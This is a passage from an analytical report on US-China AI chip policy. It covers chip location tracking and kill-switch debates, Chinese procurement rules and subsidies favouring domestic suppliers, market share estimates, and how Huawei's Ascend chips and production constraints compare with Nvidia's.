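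A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delay. A chip gives no answer if its owner has disconnected it, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine answer for it. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timed checks would give investigators useful leads if physical inspections backed them up, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

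A check of this kind does not read the data on a chip or stop the chip from working. Unlike with a backdoor, the owner can also know about it. Ordinary remote management software can do more, such as updating or restarting a machine, but the data centre's own staff normally control it.

The distinction is less reassuring to a buyer who distrusts Nvidia. Transformer describes location checks as something Nvidia could add by updating its firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. A later update could in principle add other functions. Chinese engineers can monitor a server's network traffic and cut its outside connections, which would block an ordinary shutdown command. Those measures would not help with a chip designed to stop working unless it keeps receiving a valid licence.

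The CAC was therefore roughly right that tracking technology was mature, but it seems to have overstated how mature remote shutdown was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and puts enforcement mechanisms built into chips among the least mature. The survey covers only publicly documented technology, so it can't rule out that Nvidia secretly built a cruder shutdown switch.

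### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. A House committee approved it in March, unanimously according to The Lobby News's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and in July Senate leaders prepared to add it to the annual defence bill. Beijing objected at the time (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The defence bill had not yet become law.

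In June, the original bill's Republican sponsor offered a new version as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year, instead of the original 180 days, to require security mechanisms on AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a timed location check, a periodic audit at the buyer's site, or an attestation from a trusted company that keeps control of the chips. The department could set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

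Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This answers much of what the CAC alleged, but a suspicious reader in Beijing would notice that the text does not forbid kill switches, requires the department to study ways of preventing unauthorised use, and lets it require stronger mechanisms later.

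Some of the bill's supporters want to go further. In November 2026 Foster announced plans for a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also said Nvidia representatives had privately agreed that the tracking in the current bill was feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

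Nvidia introduced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It was optional for customers at the time, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that it had no kill switch. The tool uses server data and communication delays to infer where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also monitors the chips' health and checks them for tampering.

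On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that its code is open source. Outsiders can therefore inspect the code, which they could not do with a hidden backdoor. But in 2025 Nvidia had defended monitoring software by saying it was optional and under the user's control, and it will no longer be optional for these customers.

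### Micron and Mellanox

China had already used a security finding against an American chip company. On 31 March 2023 the CAC opened a formal cybersecurity review of Micron, which makes memory chips. Seven weeks later it announced that Micron had failed. The CAC said Micron's products posed serious risks but gave no technical details. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them, and many other companies became wary too. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop selling server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered.

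The Micron ruling shows that the CAC can do lasting damage without publishing evidence. The CAC could have formally ruled Nvidia's hardware unsafe too, but Chinese companies were more dependent on Nvidia. In 2023 they could replace Micron's memory fairly easily with products from the South Korean suppliers Samsung and SK Hynix or from Chinese makers. They had no comparable replacement for Nvidia's best processors, so a formal ruling would have hurt them more and been awkward to reverse. By summoning Nvidia instead, the CAC could raise the same doubt among buyers and remain free to let Nvidia's chips in later.

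China's antitrust case against Nvidia concerned its purchase of Mellanox, not security. The competition regulator, SAMR, announced its preliminary finding against Nvidia on 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. By 1 November, China was due to suspend its investigations of American chip companies as part of a wider trade truce, according to a Bloomberg headline carried by Fortune. The timing of both steps suggests that Beijing opened the case, or at least kept it open, so that it could offer to drop it in trade talks.

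### Concern, protection or bargaining?

Chinese officials had reasonable grounds for concern. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested domestic ones for the most sensitive posts. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 had shown that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit to plant surveillance tools. According to *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report carried by Harapan Daily, American authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought might be diverted to China. Those trackers were separate from the chips, but they would give any buyer reason to inspect later deliveries more closely.

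The August 2025 notices to companies are consistent with a sincere security concern, because they discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and national security work, where it would make sense to first remove a chip that might leak data or shut down. But the September order against the RTX Pro 6000D covered chips that ByteDance and Alibaba presumably wanted for commercial work, and the reported reason was the quality of Chinese chips.

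China's treatment of the H200 is harder to explain as a security measure. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H20 and shares its basic design, so a backdoor in one would probably be in the other. The reported worry about tampering in the United States differs from the complaint in the CAC's notice. And in 2026 Beijing approved H200s for training China's most advanced models, which would be odd if officials believed that Washington could switch the chips off.

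One could defend the decision on security grounds. Limiting the number of foreign chips reduces how much computing power Washington could shut down. Training is also easier to do on an isolated network than inference, which may have to serve millions of users and exposes more personal data. A cautious regulator might therefore do roughly what Beijing did, allowing foreign chips for training and preferring domestic chips for inference.

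A desire to protect domestic suppliers explains the same choices with fewer assumptions. Regulators were strictest about the chips for which Chinese makers had the closest substitutes. If security had been their main concern, they would probably have asked how a company planned to isolate its H200s, but they reportedly asked why it could not use Chinese chips. Protecting suppliers would also explain the limits on numbers and the Hong Kong option.

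Regulators had been discouraging H20 purchases since 2024 without a security charge, so the aim of protecting domestic chipmakers doesn't explain why Beijing needed one. The simplest explanation is that the earlier guidance hadn't worked. A manager at Alibaba could treat advice to support domestic industry as a matter of cost, but would find it harder to ignore the risk of buying a chip that the government would later declare unsafe.

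Bargaining explains the summons less well than it explains the Mellanox case. The timing fits, because American and Chinese negotiators had finished a round of talks in Stockholm two days earlier. But the restrictions were still in place in December, and Beijing would probably have relaxed them after the autumn truce if it had made the accusation mainly to have something to trade.

The CAC could instead have issued the summons to influence Congress. By making tracking proposals more harmful to Nvidia, it gave a powerful American company another reason to oppose them, and Nvidia soon published a piece attacking built-in kill switches. There is no direct evidence that the CAC intended this, but the motive is plausible because the same notice could discourage both Chinese buyers from ordering the chips and American legislators from requiring tracking.

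Protectionism best explains the purchasing decisions, although officials probably had real security worries too. They seem to have worried more about depending on American hardware in general than about a particular flaw in the H20. If so, Nvidia could not have settled the matter by proving that the H20 had no such flaw, because it could not guarantee what Congress would require of the next chip.

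### What monitoring does to an offer

An American president who wanted to sell better chips to China would have to reassure Congress that the Chinese military would not get them. Location checks would give only limited reassurance. They can show that a chip that should be in Malaysia is not in China, but if Washington has licensed an H200 for Tencent in Shenzhen, confirming that the chip is there doesn't show who is using it or for what. To guard against military use, American officials would need audits, records of the work done on the chips, or some way to stop that work.

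Each of these would be more intrusive for the buyer than a location check, so more likely to deter Beijing. American export officials already need the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to inspect buyers in China. Alibaba would find it hard to use the attestation route in Huizenga's text in its own data centres, because that route relies on an American-headquartered company keeping continuous control of the chips.

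A remote off switch would make access to chips a weaker inducement for Beijing. Washington might like a switch because it could disable chips already delivered if Beijing broke its side of the deal. Without one, it can only stop future shipments. But Beijing would have less reason to value chips that the United States could disable in the kind of dispute the self-reliance policy is supposed to prepare China for.

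Private companies may care less about these security concerns. An internet company that is short of computing power might accept location checks in exchange for faster chips, especially if it could keep the monitoring software away from its data. But it would still need import approval, and officials could cite that software as a reason to refuse.

Some designs would give Beijing less reason to distrust the chips than others. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for timed location checks, and the two governments could in theory agree on one that both trusted. They could also let Chinese engineers inspect the monitoring code. Neither step would let the engineers see everything inside the chip, so distrust would still lower the value Beijing places on American hardware, though by less.

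## How do procurement rules and subsidies steer buyers to Huawei and other domestic suppliers?

A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips may still not buy Huawei's. Alibaba, for example, could rent computing power abroad, keep its old chips longer or build less. Chinese authorities have therefore also tried to increase demand for domestic chips by reserving some customers for Chinese makers and lowering running costs for others. These measures constrain government ministries much more than they do companies such as ByteDance.

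### State-funded data centres

The strictest measure applies to publicly funded data centres. Two people told Reuters in November 2025 that new projects with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would judge projects further along case by case, according to the report as carried by LexisNexis, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*.

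It is hard to tell how many projects the guidance covers. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021 and found that most Chinese data centres had received some public help with construction. A literal reading of the guidance would therefore cover much of the private sector too. One private company with state funding had planned a project using Nvidia chips in a north-western province but suspended it before breaking ground. But Reuters' sources did not name the regulator or know whether the guidance applied nationwide. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists the guidance as in force, but it last updated the entry on the day the news broke.

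The guidance covered the H20 and stronger chips such as the H200, which Washington still barred but Chinese buyers could get on the grey market. When Trump offered the H200 a month later, Beijing had already closed part of the market to it.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a draft plan for the NDRC to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, mostly run by the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Local suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). The spending would average 400 billion yuan a year, more than the whole third round of the Big Fund. Despite the article's headline, the 80% minimum would leave room for some foreign chips, which planners may want for training.

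### Approved lists

Government buyers also work from lists of approved products. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the MIIT had put AI chips on its procurement list for the first time, including processors from Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* says the ministry acted before Washington approved the H200, so the list was not a response to that approval. The list goes to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*, and it already included Chinese replacements for Microsoft Windows.

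In May 2026 China's technology security bodies certified nine AI chips from seven makers as "secure and reliable" for state procurement. According to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*, the list includes Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, two chips from Alibaba's design unit, T-Head, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Because the list names products, it is firmer evidence of policy than most reporting based on anonymous sources.

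Cambricon was missing from the list, as was Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin, which Li (2026) also noted in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*. The reason is unclear. Either company may not have applied, or its review may not have finished. Still, Cambricon's absence shows that being a prominent Chinese chipmaker does not guarantee certification.

The lists do not directly bind private companies but may still influence them. If Alibaba's cloud business wants to serve a provincial government, running the service on certified chips presumably helps.

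### Cheaper electricity

Local governments have offered subsidies to private companies too. In 2025 several companies complained to regulators that domestic chips were expensive to run. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have many data centres, responded by cutting electricity bills by up to half for large operators using Chinese chips, but not for those using foreign chips, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the beneficiaries. Both reports, and Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025), rely on the Financial Times.

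The full 50% electricity discount is large enough to cover the extra power that Chinese chips use. These chips were 30% to 50% less power-efficient than the H20, according to Financial Times figures cited by Wccftech. A chip that is 50% less efficient needs twice the electricity for the same work, so the discount brings the bill down to that of an H20. A chip that is 30% less efficient needs about 43% more electricity, so the discounted bill would be about 29% lower than for an H20.

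But electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. Suppose a chip, including its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts all year at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The electricity costs about 5,300 yuan, and halving the bill saves about 2,600 yuan (roughly $370) a year. Even the RTX Pro 6000D, a fairly cheap Nvidia chip, cost about 50,000 yuan. An operator with 100,000 chips would save some $37 million a year, but the discount probably did more to address a complaint than to change anyone's choice of chip.

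### Quotas and the preference for domestic inference

Beijing has also considered tying imports to domestic purchases. In January 2026 The Information reported, according to RTÉ, that officials were expected to require companies to buy Chinese AI chips. The Decoder (2026) describes a quota for anyone buying Nvidia chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that Beijing was still exploring a quota tied to each H200 order after approving the first 400,000 chips. No report gives a ratio or confirms that Beijing adopted the quota.

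How much a quota would cost a company depends on how many domestic chips it already plans to buy. Suppose the rule required one domestic chip for each H200, and a company wanted 10,000 H200s. If it had already planned to buy 20,000 Huawei Ascend chips, the rule would cost it nothing. If it had planned to buy no domestic chips, and each cost half as much as an H200, the rule would add 50% to its bill. As Chinese companies buy more domestic chips anyway, a one-to-one quota would affect fewer companies.

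In July 2026, officials expressed a preference for domestic chips in inference. This preference has no known legal force or penalty, but the NDRC approves each H200 purchase, so a company that ignored the preference would risk having its next application rejected. Around the same time, *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cited market sources who said Beijing was directly pressing the big AI companies to use more local chips.

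Companies can start using Huawei's Ascend chips more easily for inference than for training. A company can adapt one finished model to Ascend and then use it to answer millions of requests. During training, engineers keep changing the model, and a fault in one chip can interrupt work on thousands of others.

### How guaranteed orders can improve the chips

Domestic chipmakers have struggled to win customers partly because developers are used to Nvidia's software and reluctant to leave it. Without customers, a chipmaker has little money to improve its software and few users to find its faults. Reserving part of the market for domestic suppliers is meant to give them those customers.

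Guaranteed orders bring in revenue and spread a chip company's fixed costs over more sales. Most of the cost of designing a chip and writing its software is the same whether the company sells a few chips or many. If that cost is $500 million, it comes to $50,000 a chip on sales of 10,000 and $1,000 a chip on sales of 500,000. Predictable orders also make it less risky to reserve factory capacity and memory in advance.

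The orders also give chipmakers users who find faults in their products. When engineers at China Telecom run a model on a new chip, they may find that a calculation crashes or runs ten times more slowly than it should. The chipmaker can then fix the fault for them and for every later customer. AI developers then have a reason to release models that already work on the chip, and according to MERICS, DeepSeek has released versions tailored to domestic hardware. Smaller companies can use such models without converting them themselves. The chipmaker's designers also learn which calculations slow customers down and can improve them in the next generation of chips.

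Procurement rules help Huawei improve its chips only if buyers use them. If a local government fills a data centre with Ascends to satisfy a rule and leaves them idle, Huawei gets the money but learns very little. Favouring domestic chips for inference also teaches suppliers little about training, because many of the faults that matter in training appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks. A policy that reserves training for H200s therefore makes Chinese models better in the short run but slows the improvement of Chinese training chips.

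### What buyers pay

Switching to a domestic chip takes engineers' time, because they have to replace code written for CUDA, check that the model still gives the same answers, and find out why parts of it have become slower. A company that buys from Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon may have to do this three times, because each maker uses different software. Alibaba's engineers can reduce the problem by using T-Head's chips, because the chips' designers also work for Alibaba.

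Operators may lose more from delay. An operator that has to strip Nvidia chips out of a partly built data centre needs new servers and must wait for a domestic supplier with many other customers. Reuters warned in November 2025 that the guidance could widen the gap with the United States in AI computing power. The electricity discount doesn't shorten the wait, and none of the reported measures compensates a company for launching its model late.

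### Market shares

Chinese chipmakers have gained a lot of market share, though analysts disagree about how much. The research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, of which Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Huawei 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000. T-Head had 7% of the market in the same period, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

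Two other firms, the brokerage Bernstein and the research firm TrendForce, give different numbers. *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (TMTPost, 2025) and *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026) cite Bernstein, while *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites TrendForce.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Cambricon | All Chinese suppliers |
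|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, in TMTPost | 2024 | 66% | – | – | – |
| Bernstein, in TMTPost | 2025 | 54% | – | – | – |
| Bernstein, in ABC News | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | – | – |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | 2025 | 55% | 20% | 3% | 41% |
| TrendForce, in Deng | 2025 | 34% (all foreign makers) | – | – | 66% |
| IDC, in TechNode | January to June 2026 | 34% | 28% | 5% | – |
| Bernstein forecast, in ABC News | 2026 | 8% | 50% | – | – |
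| TrendForce forecast, in Deng | 2026 | 21% (all foreign makers) | – | – | 79% |

IDC puts foreign makers' share of the 2025 market at 59%, including AMD's 4%, while TrendForce puts it at 34%. The difference probably comes from what each firm counts. IDC counts chips shipped, while TrendForce estimates shares of the AI server market and gives a separate figure for chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves (20% for 2025 and 23% for 2026). Bernstein's two figures for Nvidia in 2025 may reflect a revision.

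Bernstein's forecast of an 8% share for Nvidia looks too low if it refers to the number of chips. Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 by June. If those were only 8% of the year's total, China would take about 8.5 million chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025. IDC's figures imply only about 2 million for the first half. Bernstein may be measuring sales value or a narrower group of products. The same doubt applies to the forecast in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market*.

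The 2 million is half of the 2025 total, which suggests that the market was not growing in units. Chinese chips seem to have mostly replaced Nvidia's rather than added to them. But unit counts treat weak and strong chips as equal, so they don't show much about how China's total computing power changed. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) described Nvidia as still ahead in July for training the most advanced models.

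Chinese procurement policy explains only part of the shift. American controls had also removed Nvidia's best chips from the legal market, and kept out the H20 for three months of 2025. In early December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers because of new American restrictions, four people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Tencent was considering moving up to half of what it had set aside for buying and renting Nvidia chips (Hindustan Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, 2026).

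### What Nvidia means by "zero"

In late 2025 Nvidia said its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero. That claim is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure of 55% for 2025, and with a Tom's Hardware report that Nvidia took in about $3 billion from China in one quarter of that year.

The claim makes more sense if it describes only new sales of advanced data-centre chips after H20 orders stopped. It leaves out the H20s Nvidia sold earlier that year, chips already running in Chinese data centres, gaming chips, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

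IDC did not explain which products made up Nvidia's 34% share in early 2026, or whether they included the B200 and B300, two Blackwell chips that Washington bars from China, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Nvidia had still earned nothing from H200s in China by May, so the 678,000 chips must have been mostly other models, and some may have come through the grey market.

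Nvidia has a reason to prefer the lower figure for its share of the Chinese market. Jensen Huang has argued that American controls force the company to hand that $50 billion market to Huawei, and a share of zero makes his argument more striking.

### The suppliers' finances

Smaller Chinese chipmakers are growing very fast, but from a small base. Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hart (2026) in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, which implies revenue of about $9 million a year earlier. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 were 13 times Biren's revenue for that half-year.

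Cambricon's revenue surged before the reported data-centre guidance and the MIIT's new procurement list, so neither can explain the growth. For the first half of 2025, it reported revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan ($400 million), more than 40 times as much as a year before, and a profit of about 1 billion yuan after a loss. It had already gained its customers because of demand for AI and the shortage of Nvidia chips. Huawei is the largest supplier but does not publish separate accounts for Ascend, so it is hard to tell whether its AI chips are profitable.

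### Does protection produce bad chips?

Critics of protected markets usually object that suppliers with guaranteed customers have little reason to improve. When Beijing began its push for domestic hardware, Chinese chips were worse and scarcer than Western ones, according to MERICS. China has also wasted money on chipmaking before. Hongxin, a Wuhan chipmaker backed by local government, planned to invest 128 billion yuan but collapsed without producing chips commercially.

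Reserving customers is less wasteful than that in one respect, because a supplier has to deliver a chip before anyone pays for it. Chinese makers also compete with one another, so a bank that cannot buy from Nvidia can still choose Huawei over Biren. But nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracked increased their shipments in the first half of 2026, so buyers were not yet forcing many of them out of the market.

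Defenders of the policy can argue that domestic chips are selling because China needs them. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Even Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has said that importing advanced chips could relieve pressure on AI research, according to MERICS. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* reports that the July plan to admit some H200s was also a response to a shortage.

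The shortage weakens both the claim that Chinese companies are buying chips nobody needs and the case for protecting domestic suppliers. If Huawei can sell every Ascend it makes, blocking the purchase of an H200 does not give Huawei another sale and only leaves a Chinese company with less computing power. In that case, procurement rules mostly decide which customers get Ascends first.

Beijing could still have a reason to limit imports during a shortage. A company that gets enough H200s can put off converting its software, and may go back to Nvidia when domestic chips become plentiful. If this is Chinese officials' main worry, they have less to fear from imports for companies that have already switched to domestic chips.

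## Can domestic chips replace the ones on offer?

How much a Chinese company loses by buying from Huawei depends on which Nvidia chip it would otherwise have bought and whether it wants to train models or run them. Huawei's newest chip is better than the H20 in most respects and weaker than the H200. Huawei also cannot make enough of these chips, which is a bigger problem for most buyers than the chips' performance.

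### The chips compared

The table gives arithmetic speed for 8-bit numbers in petaflops (million billion calculations a second). AI developers often accept this low precision because it is fast. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads from its memory. The B300 is a current Blackwell chip, and Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Speed relative to an H100 | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Volume supply |
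|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 5 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | late 2025 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.75 (at 16 bits) | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.0 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 0.5 | 144 (some 96) | 4.0 | late 2026 |

The Ascend figures come mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, and most of the Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's specifications. The 910C has no circuits for the usual 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits.

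The 950 is slower than the older 910C on this measure. Huawei built it with much smaller pieces of silicon, probably because large ones are hard to make in China. The 950 can calculate in 4 bits, at 2 petaflops. The H20 and H200 lack circuits for that, so a company willing to run a model in 4 bits can get about as much computing speed from a 950 as from an H200 running in 8 bits. DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model in both formats, according to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). The B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops in 4 bits, nearly seven times the 950's speed.

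The third column counts chips in H100-equivalents, the usual unit for adding up different chip models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions against relying on peak speed alone. Peak speed does not account for memory, the links between chips, or software, and Huawei's software probably makes its chips perform worse in practice than their H100-equivalent figures indicate.

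### Why inference depends on memory bandwidth

Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, it must read much of the model from memory again, along with stored data from the conversation so far.

Suppose a model has to read 40 gigabytes from memory for each token. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 100 tokens a second for one user. An H200 could produce at most 120, only 20% more, even though it does arithmetic far faster. This is why the H20 has remained useful. LMSYS found it still widely deployed in August 2026.

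Operators get more out of a chip by serving many users at once, because the chip can read the model from memory once and use it for all of them. As they add users, arithmetic speed matters more. A chip with good memory bandwidth and slow arithmetic therefore does well with a few users but falls behind with many.

Huawei designed the two versions of the 950 around these stages. The 950PR is for prefill and probably uses cheaper, slower memory, while the 950DT uses the scarce high-bandwidth memory and is better for decode.

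Memory bandwidth is also easier to match than arithmetic speed for a company that is several years behind. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years.

### Why training depends on links and reliability

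The chips in a training run must combine their results before starting the next step, so slow links between them delay the whole run. If a chip breaks, the engineers may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

The risk of a failure grows with the number of chips. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours. A company that needed 20,000 weaker chips to do the same work would have one about every two hours. Failures disrupt inference less than training, because an operator can usually send a user's request to another machine.

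Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with fast optical links, while Nvidia's Blackwell rack joins 72 chips. At the speeds in the table, the Huawei system has the computing power of about 290 H100s, and the Nvidia rack has that of about 180. Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to get that 60% advantage, and each has less than half the link speed of a Blackwell chip.

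Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips and was due in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei advertises links of about 1 terabyte a second per chip, slightly faster than Blackwell's. But in Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. In the SuperPoD, data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared connections, which may be congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this slows the system.

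Linking more chips takes more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre has 170 megawatts of power for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A Blackwell rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Huawei therefore needs about three times as much power for the same rated computing, though the 170 megawatts is the site's estimated capacity, not its measured use.

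The extra power use matters less in China than elsewhere because China has plenty of electricity. An operator there can accept an inefficient chip more easily than an American operator who is waiting for a grid connection.

### How much Huawei makes

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei's output of AI computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to about 2% in 2027. The estimates multiply each company's projected number of chips by their rated speed. The percentage falls even though Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia is also making more and its chips are improving faster.

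Epoch AI has since used a similar method with more detail on where Huawei gets its memory. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output will rise from 4.5 million chips to 5.9 million. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to about 23 million. That puts Huawei's total at just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no higher than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

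The 2025 figure is very close to IDC's count of Huawei's shipments in China. The 2026 figure may be too high, because Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half of the year to reach it, based on IDC's count for the first half. But it matches Huawei's own expectation, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Whether Huawei can replace the chips offered to China depends on how its output compares with those chips, not with Nvidia's total output, which serves the whole world. Washington had licensed 879,000 American chips by May 2026. If each was as fast as an H200, together they would provide about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year.

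### What limits production

With TSMC off limits, Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its older machines have to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more error-prone. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay at about two to one through 2030.

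Yield is the share of finished pieces of silicon, called dies, that work. Defects fall more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12%.

The same formula shows why Huawei made the 950 smaller. It gives a yield of about 18% for dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) and 35% for dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer. SMIC's real yields are not public, and these percentages depend entirely on the 70% in the example.

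Huawei also sells imperfect parts. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. They think only a fraction of dies and memory stacks meet the target, so Huawei pairs weaker silicon with weaker memory. A count of "Ascend 950s" therefore includes some chips slower than specified.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls cut off the supply at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

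Epoch AI divides Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 by their memory. About 750,000 are 950PRs, which don't need HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled memory. Only 240,000, all 950DTs, use Chinese HBM. The smuggling estimates are very uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Huawei's 910C is a Chinese design that relies heavily on imported parts. A teardown found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A company that replaces its H20s with 910Cs no longer depends on Nvidia, but those chips are built from a stockpile of foreign parts that Huawei cannot legally refill.

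Chinese HBM production is growing fast. CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and may reach 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Epoch AI. But if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would still produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Huawei could raise that total by making more chips like the 950PR, but they have less bandwidth.

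### Replacing 600,000 H200s

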